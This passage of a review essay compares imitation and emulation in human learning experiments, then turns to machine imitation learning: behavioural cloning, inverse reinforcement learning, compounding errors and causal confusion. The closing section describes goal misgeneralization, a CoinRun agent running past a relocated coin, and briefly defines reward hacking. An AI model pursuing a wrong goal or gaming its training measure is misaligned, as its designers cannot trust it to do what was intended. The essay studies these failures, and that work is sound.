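This model correctly predicted 76.5% of choices in the first study and 74.9% in the second, for people whose data the researchers had not used to fit it. An imitation-only model predicted about 71%, and an emulation-only model about 68%.

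As the researchers expected, people relied most on emulation when the machines were easy to tell apart and the valuable colour changed often. The average weight on emulation in that condition was 0.60 in the first study and 0.55 in the second. When the machines were hard to tell apart and the colour was stable, it was 0.47 and 0.43.

This shift is modest, but the formula limits how far the weight can move. For someone with no bias, ω can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73, so the model could not have represented a person who switched completely between strategies.

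A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Emulation alone explained choices better than imitation alone whenever the machines were easy to tell apart. When they were hard to tell apart, imitation explained choices better if the valuable colour rarely changed, and neither had an advantage if it changed often.

### Signs of both strategies in the brain

The scans led Charpentier and colleagues to revise their model. In both studies, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain, rose and fell with the reliability of emulation. Earlier work had linked this region to choosing between habit-like learning and planning. Activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people's minds, followed the same pattern. The evidence for this second region is weaker because its result in the first study would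 not have been significant in a two-sided test.

However, the signals for the reliability of imitation did not replicate, so the researchers tried a simpler model. In this model, people copy the partner's most recent available action, and how much they do so depends only on the reliability of emulation. People therefore fall back on copying when they can't work out the goal.

The simpler model predicted choices as accurately as the original in the first study and slightly better in the second, at 76.2%. It also helped identify a brain signal for imitation that did appear in both studies. When the partner stopped repeating an earlier choice, activity increased in an area that helps prepare movements. A separate area further forward responded when the partner's choice changed the participant's beliefs about which colour was valuable. The brain may therefore keep both strategies ready, though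 scans like these show only correlations.

The researchers developed this model after seeing the data from both studies, so it needs a new test. In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang also warn that small brain-imaging studies often miss real effects. The missing imitation signals are therefore only weak evidence that the brain does not track how reliable imitation is.

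Levy and colleagues later found that one-step imitation was also the better form of copying in the fishing game, which supports one part of the revised model. In their models, they kept the balance between strategies fixed within each level of stakes, so they did not test whether reliability changes that balance.

Other evidence suggests that the demonstrator's predictability does matter. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, describe an experiment in which people imitated more when others' actions were predictable. The experimenters used magnetic stimulation to alter activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, and the results suggested that this region controls the effect. This effect would be hard to explain with a model in which only the reliability of emulation matters.

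People also seem to choose demonstrators who suit their strategy. In another experiment in Morishita and Suzuki's review, participants generally preferred to learn from partners who chose consistently over ones who experimented a lot. Those who preferred consistent partners mainly copied actions, while those who preferred experimenters relied more on seeing which choices had turned out well for the partner. Morishita and Suzuki call the second strategy emulation, but it doesn't require the learner to infer anyone's goal.

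### Simple rules that can replace inference

Some social learning that looks intelligent may not require inferring goals. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won more often. Between turns, participants saw which symbol another player chose but not whether that player won. They believed the other player was a fellow participant, but a computer generated the choices.

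The researchers compared three explanations of how the demonstrations influenced people. A demonstration might only nudge the learner's next choice, or it might help the learner infer how much the demonstrator valued each symbol. Alternatively, the learner might treat the demonstrator's choice as if it were a small reward:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i × [1 − Q(d)]

Here d is the symbol the demonstrator chose, and α_i is the learning rate for imitation. The equation resembles the one for imitation in the fishing game, but Q also reflects the learner's own wins and losses.

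This third explanation fitted best in three experiments, with 24, 44 and 302 people. Demonstrations also still influenced the second choice people made afterwards, which a brief nudge could not explain. Inference about the demonstrator's values also predicted a lasting influence, so this result is weaker evidence against that explanation. The main evidence against it is that its model fitted people's choices less well overall.

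When the demonstrator chose the better symbol only 20% of the time, a model that left out the demonstrator's influence fitted participants' choices best, so participants were not copying blindly.

These results are consistent with those from the fishing game. Najar and colleagues' participants had the same two options as the demonstrator and also wanted to win, so they had little to gain from asking why the demonstrator had chosen a symbol. In the fishing game, the reason mattered because the mentor sometimes lacked the best boat.

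Keßler and colleagues tested a similar rule in their simulated maze. Some learners added a bonus to the value of each action they saw the expert take in a particular place. With or without a causal model, these learners earned as much as the expert while it was present. They continued to do well after it left, unlike learners that had no causal model and had only moved towards the expert.

But when Keßler and colleagues swapped two rewards, the bonuses became misleading and performance dropped, although learners with a causal model recovered. The simulations did not include a learner that inferred the expert's goals, so they can't show how much inference would have added.

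### How groups can find the right balance without planning

A group can also pass on procedures or goals without anyone weighing the drawbacks of each. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, studied this with 1,093 people in 12 small "cultures". In each culture, six generations of about 15 people played another fishing game. Players chose between baits, received a message of advice from the previous generation, and could edit it before passing it on.

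In half the cultures, each bait kept catching the same fish. In the other half, which bait caught which fish changed with every generation, though the most valuable fish stayed the same. The researchers did not tell players about these changes or give them reliable information about which fish was best. Messages from more successful players were more likely to reach the next generation.

The first messages recommended either a bait (a procedure) or a fish (a goal). By the last generation of the stable cultures, 95.5% of messages mentioned bait and only 23.6% mentioned fish. In the changing cultures, 78.7% mentioned fish. Players didn't know whether their world was stable or changing, so they could not have chosen their advice to suit it. Much of this difference came from the selection of successful players' messages.

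In the last generation of the changing cultures, however, 79.8% of messages still mentioned bait, mostly to explain which bait caught which fish. This information had been correct for the writer but was out of date for the reader. Bait choices improved significantly over the generations only in the stable cultures, though the estimated trends in the two conditions were close enough that the difference may be due to chance.

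The experiment shows that frequent changes in what works can favour advice about goals over advice about procedures. It examines what people pass on, so it doesn't show how an individual learner chooses a strategy.

### Is copying really the cheap option?

Levy and colleagues assume that emulation is harder than copying, but they acknowledge that research on other primates raises a problem for this assumption. Apes mostly emulate, while close copying is much more characteristic of humans. If emulation were harder, it would be odd for apes to prefer it.

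*The direct perception hypothesis* describes the received view that imitation is rarer than emulation because it is more complex. The article points out that this view fits badly with the theory that observers directly perceive an action's physical movements and physical outcome. If that theory were right, copying the movements should be simpler than emulation, because an emulator has to come up with different ones. The article proposes instead that perceiving the intention behind an action makes the action harder to copy precisely.

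Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. In the fishing game, imitation only means choosing the same boat, which is much easier than matching someone's body movements. An ape's emulation may not involve inferring goals, which would make it much simpler than the Bayesian emulation in the fishing game.

Copying therefore takes more effort when the actions are harder to reproduce, and emulation takes more when the goal is harder to infer and plan for. Levy and colleagues' proposed follow-ups would make emulation harder. Another experiment could make copying harder by having the mentor reach each boat through a long sequence of moves that the learner would have to repeat exactly to copy. If people weigh effort, they should copy less as the sequence gets longer, even when the goal is no easier to infer.

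## When the finished product hides how it was made

A learner can't copy a method when nobody is left to demonstrate or describe it. In 1820, an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fish spears, and bows and arrows. The Polar Inuit buried these objects with their owners, so the existing ones soon disappeared too. *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners* (Derex, Godelle and Raymond, 2012) reports that the community lived without them for more than 40 years. People remembered kayaks but didn't know how to make them.

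Product-copying means learning from a finished object alone, and process-copying means learning from the sequence of steps that made it. A product-copier sees even less than an observer in a ghost condition, who watches the objects move. A process-copier may be able to learn from a list of steps without watching anyone perform them, just as a language model can learn from written solutions.

The Polar Inuit lost their teachers, their skilled builders and then the objects themselves, so we can't tell from their history how much each loss mattered, but experiments can separate the effects of these losses.

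### Fishing nets with hidden rules

Derex, Godelle and Raymond designed a computer game in which players could see a net without being able to tell how to build it. They recruited 120 adults from universities in Montpellier and put them in groups of five. Each player had 15 tries at building a virtual fishing net, with up to three minutes per try. The player chose a grid, strung ropes of three thicknesses between its points and tied knots. The program calculated how many fish the net caught.

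The catch depended partly on two rules about the order of construction, which the players did not know:

- When two ropes met at a point, the player had to knot them together before adding another rope.
- Thicker ropes had to go on before thinner ones.

Two nets could therefore look identical but catch different amounts.

Between tries, all players saw the scores of the others in their group. Individual learners saw nothing else. Product-copiers could click on a score to see a picture of that player's net, and process-copiers could click on it to see how the player had built the net, step by step. Each condition had 40 people in eight groups.

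About 87% of players failed to build a working net on their first try. Scores then rose in all three conditions, and players who copied the process finished with the highest total scores. The table shows the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had no real effect.

| Comparison | Total over 15 tries | Best single try |
|---|---|---|
| Process-copiers and individual learners | less than 0.1% | 0.06% |
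| Process-copiers and product-copiers | 3% | 9% |
| Product-copiers and individual learners | 16% | 22% |

Process-copiers had significantly higher total scores than both other groups at the 5% level, but product-copiers did not score significantly higher than people who had seen only their own nets. The pictures may still have helped a little, because eight groups per condition are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

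The evidence is weaker for the best single try, where the difference between process-copiers and product-copiers was not statistically significant. The top player in each group did about equally well in all three conditions. Less successful players looked at other people's nets more often, so seeing the steps may mainly have helped weaker players catch up.

Copying also made the nets more alike, especially when players could see the steps. Even groups that had no contact with one another converged on a similar shape that was not the best available, so accurate copying can preserve a mediocre design.

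Derex and colleagues chose the hidden rules so that a picture would not be enough to rebuild a net, so it is unsurprising that players who copied the product were at a disadvantage. Their failure to make up for the missing information by experimenting is more informative. They had 15 tries, and each time a net broke or they failed to tie a knot in time, they had a reminder that the process mattered.

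Seeing only the finished product can help more when the missing steps are easier to guess. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), students combined simple resources, in any order, to discover tools such as axes, which they could then use to make totem poles. Students working alone for 45 minutes scored 181 points on average. Those in groups of six scored 1,461 when they could see one another's discoveries and the recipes for them. When they could see only the discoveries, they scored 654, still more than three times the solo score. Someone who sees an axe can guess its ingredients much more easily than someone who sees a finished net can guess the order of its knots.

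### Paper aeroplanes, baskets and towers

An earlier experiment found no advantage in seeing the process. In *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2009) asked 700 people in 70 small "societies" to build paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. Depending on the condition, people could watch others building, inspect finished planes or receive spoken instruction. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve as new people replaced earlier ones.

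A paper aeroplane shows where the folds are and gives good clues to their order. Derex and colleagues also point out that most Western children have made one, so adults can fill in much of the process from memory. This suggests a way to reconcile the two experiments: a finished object is enough when learners can work out how to make it from its visible features and what they already know. If important steps leave no trace and can't easily be guessed, learners need information about the process.

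The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. For example, the planes were physical and the nets virtual, and players in the net game competed with members of their own group for money. Results from other building tasks give the explanation mixed support.

Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, used a less familiar task, making a basket to carry as much rice as possible. Builders worked in chains of six and could use 13 materials. Some inspected earlier baskets and learned how much rice each had carried, some watched the previous person build, and some received advice from earlier builders. The baskets improved in all three conditions, and the amount of rice they carried did not differ significantly between conditions.

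Teaching made the baskets stronger. Among baskets made after the first builder in each chain, 1 of 50 broke when people had been taught, compared with 10 of 50 when they had watched and 14 of 50 when they had seen only finished baskets. People in this last group also changed the materials more from one basket to the next, but their baskets still improved, so the improvement did not depend on close copying.

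This comparison may underestimate the benefit of watching, because the people who watched never learned how much rice the earlier baskets had carried. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, found that weight-bearing devices made of reeds and clay improved when people could imitate, but not when they saw only the finished products. Some of the devices had hidden internal structures, which fits the proposed condition. But as Zwirner and Thornton point out, this time the people who saw only finished products did not know how well the earlier devices had worked. Those people may have failed because they couldn't tell which designs were good.

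Product-copying can also be surprisingly exact. In *End State Copying by Humans (Homo sapiens)* (Caldwell, Schillinger and colleagues, 2012), 80 adults saw two finished towers, or photographs of them. Then, without being told to copy, they tried to build the tallest possible tower from spaghetti and modelling clay. The towers they saw were based on a cube for half the participants and on a tripod for the other half.

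Participants copied the cube about as closely as the tripod, although the cube was a worse design. Those who had seen cubes built towers with a median height of about 51 centimetres, compared with between 72 and 78 centimetres for those who had seen tripods. Among the people who had seen cubes, those who copied more closely built shorter towers. Learners who work out the method for themselves may therefore still copy unhelpful details of the result, much as children copy useless steps. But both towers shown to each participant had the same design, and Caldwell and colleagues suggest that participants may have reasonably concluded that earlier builders had avoided the alternatives because they were worse.

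### What a list of steps leaves out

Even a full sequence of pictures may not be enough to learn a skill. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked 115 students to tie one of four knots. All had a finished knot to examine and a picture of it. Some also had a booklet of pictures showing the knot at each stage. Others had the booklet and a fellow student who had mastered the knot and could demonstrate it and give advice.

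Nearly everyone managed the two simple knots. The average scores for the two difficult ones, where 5 means a perfect knot and 1 means no part of it was complete, were:

| What the learner had | Purcell Prusik loop | Trucker's hitch |
|---|---|---|
| Finished knot | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Finished knot and booklet | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Finished knot, booklet and teacher | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Teaching clearly helped with the difficult knots, but the booklet made no reliable difference overall. With only about ten learners for each combination of knot and condition, the study could have missed a benefit limited to one knot. The pictures also showed no hands, so learners had to work out how to get from one stage to the next, which may be hard for a beginner even when it is obvious to an expert.

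People who inherit recipes don't inherit the benefits of practice either. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, returned to the totem-pole game with 570 students. In some chains, four people played in turn for 25 minutes each, inheriting the recipes the previous person had collected. For comparison, other students played four such sessions alone, on separate days, and kept their recipes from one session to the next.

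Scores rose along the chains, but after 100 minutes of total playing time, the students who kept practising were well ahead, by an average of 285 points (95% interval about 147 to 423). In their fourth session, they needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild everything they had already discovered. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes to rebuild a smaller collection, which left less time for new discoveries. The returning students could also remember which combinations had failed, while the recipes recorded only the successes.

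Improvement along a chain therefore shows that people can build on inherited knowledge, but not that a chain does better than one person practising for the same total time. In the basket experiment, people who built six baskets alone improved about as much as the chains did. In the 2015 totem-pole experiment, the groups of six beat people working alone, but each group had six times as much playing time in total.

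The comparison between product-copiers and process-copiers in the net game is less affected because every player had the same number of tries. The result also doesn't show that individuals could do without culture. Derex and colleagues point out that passing on knowledge lets people get around limits such as lifespan, which a 100-minute experiment can't test.

### Faster wheels without better understanding

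Someone who inherits a complete design can improve it without knowing why it works. Derex and other researchers demonstrated this in Lille with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that participants could move towards or away from the hub. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to set spinning, and an off-centre balance can give it a quicker start.

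Each person in a chain of five had five tries and was given the previous person's last two arrangements, along with their speeds. Afterwards, participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154. Yet the average test score hardly changed, at 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, so later generations did not know more about the wheel. Participants did know something about it, because guessing among the three possible answers, one of which was that a pair would be equally fast, would have given a score of about 3.3.

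In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels did not improve noticeably faster as a result. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the spread of the weights and the balance of the wheel. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they came to understand that factor better and the other one worse.

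Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, and they disagree about what it means. A team in Lyon concluded that people's reasoning about physical objects plays an important part in improving technology. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then tested 90 people in Gothenburg and found the same general pattern as in Lille (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). In all three cities, the wheels came close to the maximum speed by the fourth generation.

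Högberg and colleagues object that the experiment records what people do, not how they think, so it can't show that they improved the wheel without causal reasoning. This seems right, because participants in Lille favoured arrangements that were likely to help rather than choosing at random, so they must have had some useful intuitions. The experiment does show that designs can improve while scores on a test of understanding stay the same.

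Participants could also see the whole design and copy it exactly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people will often need to know why a technique works once the materials or the environment change. The wheel experiment does not test this argument because the researchers kept the same wheel and track. Knowing why an arrangement was fast would have mattered most if they had changed either one.

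Inheriting solutions may also make people think less about why the solutions work. In *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018), participants tried to open a series of virtual safes by putting four keys into four slots. A hidden rule determined which of the 24 possible orders opened each safe. Some participants played alone and others in groups of four. Whenever one member of a group opened a safe, the game gave the solution to the members who had failed.

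With the easier of two rules, group members had about a 99% chance of opening a safe by the 30th try, compared with 34% for people playing alone. The researchers then stopped sharing solutions, and by the 40th try the group members' chance had fallen to 57%, which was not reliably better than the 42% for people who had always played alone.

People playing alone needed about three successes to have a better than even chance of working out the rule. Group members needed about seven while they were still searching, and about 23 if someone else constantly supplied the answers. But with the harder rule, about a third of group members worked it out, compared with only 3 of 40 solo players. Many solo players never opened a safe, so they had no correct answers to learn from. People may therefore learn less from each example when others supply the solutions, but also get examples they would never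 have found themselves.

### Inheriting a rule of thumb

A demonstrator can also pass on a rule, which falls between an exact method and a bare result. By one traditional rule, a kayak should be about three times as long as the kayaker is tall. An exact copy of another person's kayak would suit that person's height, whereas the rule works for people of different heights. But the builder still has to work out everything else.

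*Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) compared the two kinds of inheritance in an experiment with 400 adults. Participants assigned eight guests to eight rooms and tried to make the guests as happy as possible. Guests had hidden preferences about their rooms, and some also had preferences about their neighbours. After each of ten tries, participants saw only a total score.

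They then submitted one more arrangement and a rule of the form "X and Y must be neighbours". One new participant received the first person's arrangement, and another received the rule. Each passed on the same kind of information they had received to a third generation.

The arrangement was a complete solution that the next person could reproduce exactly, while the rule left many arrangements possible. Eight guests can be put in eight rooms in 40,320 ways. Because the rooms formed a ring, a given pair of guests would be neighbours in two-sevenths of these, so someone who followed the rule would still have 11,520 arrangements to choose from.

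The table compares the first generation with the two kinds of learner in the second.

| Average | Inherited nothing | Inherited an arrangement | Inherited a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different arrangements tried, out of 11 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Total score | 5,156 | 6,081 | 5,959 |
| Score on the last try | 502 | 547 | 527 |
| Guests in the same room as in the first person's arrangement | n/a | 58% | 15% |
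| Neighbours in common with the first person's arrangement | n/a | 67% | 39% |

Both kinds of inheritance helped people do better than the person before them. Those who inherited an arrangement had slightly higher total scores, partly because they could start with a good solution. By the last try, the two groups did not reliably differ. Both groups' total scores rose again in the third generation, though nobody found the best possible arrangement.

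People who inherited a rule tried more arrangements, and more varied ones. They put guests in the same rooms as the first person had no more often than chance would predict, but they put the same guests next to each other more often than that. They had kept part of the solution's structure without copying the solution itself. But their arrangements were slightly less varied than those of people who had inherited nothing, so the rule narrowed their search a little.

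The written theories in the wheel experiment also narrowed people's search, but they didn't make the wheels faster. People received those theories in addition to two complete designs, and most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. The rules about guests were simple and easy to apply, and Perez and Derex paid participants extra for correct ones. In the chains that passed on rules, the share of correct rules also rose over the generations, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. A rule of thumb is probably most useful when it is correct and leaves the learner free to explore other things that matter.

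Perez and Derex predict that rules of thumb will have a greater advantage when the environment changes. If a patch of mushrooms disappears, a forager who knows only that patch won't know where else to look, while one who knows that older forests have more mushrooms will. The experiment did not test this prediction, because the guests' preferences never changed. Rules can also go out of date. If two guests stopped getting along, a rule that kept them together would be as misleading as a copied arrangement that did the same.

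## Copying actions and inferring goals in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have methods for copying what a demonstrator does and for inferring what the demonstrator wants. Equations define both kinds of method, so researchers can state exactly what the learner takes from a demonstration, which is much harder when the learner is a chimpanzee.

### Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

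Behavioural cloning starts with recordings of what the demonstrator did in each situation. The policy gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the policy to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = Σ log(1 ÷ π(a | s))

The sum runs over all the recorded steps, where s is the situation, a is the action the demonstrator took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. A probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss at that step, while a probability of 1% adds 4.6. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

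This loss does not depend on what the actions achieve. If researchers applied behavioral cloning to demonstrations with Horner and Whiten's clear box, a policy that left out the demonstrator's useless poke would have a higher loss than one that copied it.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the recordings. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, describe the idea as taking a model of how a roughly rational agent behaves and running it backwards, from behaviour to reward. In a standard version of the model, trajectories with higher rewards are more likely:

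P(τ | R) = exp(β × R(τ)) ÷ Σ_τ′ exp(β × R(τ′))

A trajectory τ is a whole sequence of situations and actions, and R(τ) is its total reward. The sum covers every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks those with higher reward. The learner combines this likelihood with its prior expectations, as in the earlier formula for inferring a goal. It then has to find a policy that earns the inferred reward, either by planning with a causal model or by practising.

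Many rewards can explain the same demonstration equally well. Suppose a demonstrator stands where three equally long corridors meet and walks down the right-hand one, where a coin lies next to a lamp. The other corridors are empty. With β at 1, four candidate rewards compare like this:

| What the demonstrator values | Chance of going right once | Chance of going right three times | Where to go if the lamp moves to the left corridor |
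|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, worth 2 | 79% | 49% | Right |
| Lamp, worth 2 | 79% | 49% | Left |
| Coin and lamp, worth 1 each | 79% | 49% | Either |
| Nothing | 33% | 4% | Anywhere |

Three demonstrations are good evidence that the demonstrator values something, but the top three rewards would stay tied even after a thousand more like them, because the coin and the lamp are always in the same place. To break the tie, the learner needs a demonstration with the two in different places, or a prior belief, for example that people care more about coins than lamps.

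### Recordings without actions

Cloning requires a record of the demonstrator's actions in a form the learner can use, such as joint angles or button presses. A video shows one situation, s, changing to the next, s′, but not the muscle or motor commands that caused the change.

When a video doesn't record the demonstrator's actions, a learner can guess them using an inverse dynamics model, which estimates P(a | s, s′), the probability that action a turned state s into state s′. The learner can train this model by trying actions and observing the results, then use it to label the video with actions and clone them. Alternatively, trainers can reward the learner for bringing about the situations shown in the video by any means. This second approach is closer to emulation, particularly object movement re-enactment.

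A machine learning from video is in roughly the same position as an animal watching a live demonstrator. It can see a person's hands and where they are looking as they open a box, but it doesn't receive a record of their actions, just as an ape doesn't receive a demonstrator's muscle commands. Learning from video is a bit like learning in a ghost condition, which also lacks the demonstrator's actions, but a ghost condition doesn't show the hands or gaze either. When a machine is given recorded actions, it has information that no animal observer has.

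A closer counterpart to the ghost condition would be a machine that watched the wind shake fruit from a tree and then shook the branch itself. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, propose this as a challenge for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recordings without further practice. They knew of no technique in that field that could extract the necessary information from video. An inverse dynamics model might help a machine that had already shaken some branches estimate which of its actions would have the same effect as the wind.

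### Small mistakes and unfamiliar situations

A clone learns only from situations that the demonstrator reached. After a small mistake, it may find itself somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as:

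J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the clone's expected total cost, J(π*) is the demonstrator's, and T is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone acts differently from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator would meet. T is squared because a longer task gives the clone more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps on which that mistake can add to the cost.

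Suppose ε is 0.001, a single mistake puts the clone off course for good, and each step off course counts as 1 in the bound. In a 100-step task, the clone spends 4.9 steps off course on average, and the bound is 10. In a 200-step task, the average rises to 18.8 and the bound to 40. Doubling the length almost quadruples the average. If the clone could recover from each mistake immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

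Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, collects demonstrations in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. The partly trained policy attempts the task, and the expert says what it would have done at each point. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss now grows with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. This is a big improvement if the expert can recover quickly, but not if the mistake sends a car off a cliff, because u is then as large as the loss for the whole remaining task. The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

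For more than a decade, many researchers took the squared term to mean that cloning was inherently bad at long tasks. Foster and colleagues revised this view in 2024. The old argument starts from an error rate per step and assumes that each error may ruin the rest of the attempt. They instead bounded the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an attempt. A departure can't cost more than the total reward for the attempt, however many others follow it. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, this leads to:

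lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2N ÷ δ) ÷ n

R is the highest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner is choosing among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a total reward of at most 1, 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.05, the clone loses at most about 0.085. The task's length does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for 100 steps and 10,000. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the task's length, but the bound grows only in proportion to that length.

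The result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator and that N doesn't grow with the length of the task. N usually grows if the learner has a separate policy for each step. In that case, or if the demonstrator acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length when every step earns a reward. Most modern systems use one network for all steps, so the exception for separate policies rarely applies. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on longer tasks.

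A robot's errors can grow even faster than the squared term. A clone can match a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

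This can happen even in a system that would settle down if left alone. In their proof, the learner faces two possible systems that its recordings can't tell apart. The right corrections for one system destabilise the other, so a learner that copies them closely risks destabilising the system it controls. The result applies to clones that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe. It also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't practise in the environment, so inferring the goal does not avoid the problem in that case. But the result describes a worst case. Errors did not build up this way in Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also had continuous actions.

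Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) report in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics can prevent the exponential growth. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the situation in between. This helps because constant checking lets the clone respond to its own errors and amplify them. Chunking works if the system is stable without correction. If it isn't, trainers can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions, so that the recordings show how the demonstrator recovers. In simulations, adding noise worked about as well as DAgger with one robot and more reliably with another, without repeatedly going back to the expert.

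### Braking because the brake light is on

A clone may also learn to rely on a cue that predicts the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two driving models trained on the same recordings. Both are given a view of the road, but the first model's view also includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. Once that model is driving, the light comes on only if it brakes, so the model may not brake for a pedestrian.

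This is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely correlates with the demonstrator's actions. It resembles one explanation of overimitation, that children mistake useless steps for causes. But those children would be wrong about what releases the toy from the box, whereas the driving model is wrong about what made the driver brake.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave clones extra information about the demonstrator's previous action. In the video game Pong, they showed it as a number in the corner of the screen. The clone that saw the number was better at predicting the demonstrator's moves in new recordings but worse at playing. They also cited an earlier experiment by Wang and collaborators with driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where some clones could see the car's past positions:

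| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a great deal between runs, but the clone with less information did better on all three measures of driving. It had the higher prediction error, though, so a trainer who looked only at that error would have chosen the other clone, which drove worse.

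To solve this problem, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could base its actions on any subset of the available information. To choose a subset, they either tested which ones earned the most reward or asked an expert what to do when different subsets led to different actions. Both approaches use information that the original recordings lack. Adding more recordings of the same kind may not help, since the light would come on in all of them.

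Systems that learn a reward can still rely on the wrong features. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which systems learned rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of attempts, and this happened even after many comparisons.

Researchers have since found more specific remedies. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator looked to direct the clone's attention to what mattered. It also improves an earlier method that hides objects from the clone at random during training. But *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that earlier remedies generally assume that the true cause is somewhere in the clone's observations. If the driver braked for a hazard that the camera missed, the clone cannot find that hazard by attending to different parts of the camera images.

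*What Matters, When?* (2026) reviews evidence that robot policies trained to copy demonstrations still respond to irrelevant objects in view, including policies built on large models that have already learned from images and text.

The robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new form of causal confusion and a simple way to avoid it. Guo, Dong and colleagues leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small module to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If the model would move the arm 5 centimetres and the operator moves it 3, the module should learn a correction of −2.

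Guo and colleagues withhold the large model's planned action from the module. If the module were given that action, it could cancel it by subtracting it, and would then have to work out the operator's action from the camera images alone. They prove that this is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, which is far too hard for a small module with little data. With the action withheld and two hours of human data, success at plugging a connector into a real socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, more than with a variant of DAgger. They still call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

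### The coin at the end of the level

A learner that pursues a goal can handle unfamiliar situations better than a clone, but only if it has the right goal. The best-known example of a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, has to get past obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right.

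In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels like these, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had fallen into a pit, that would have been a failure of skill instead.

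The agent learned from reward rather than demonstrations, so this was not a failure of inverse reinforcement learning, but the ambiguity is the same as in the corridor example. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" always required the same behaviour, so the reward was the same for both. The failure also differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training measure without doing what its designers meant, because this agent scored badly on that measure once the coin moved.

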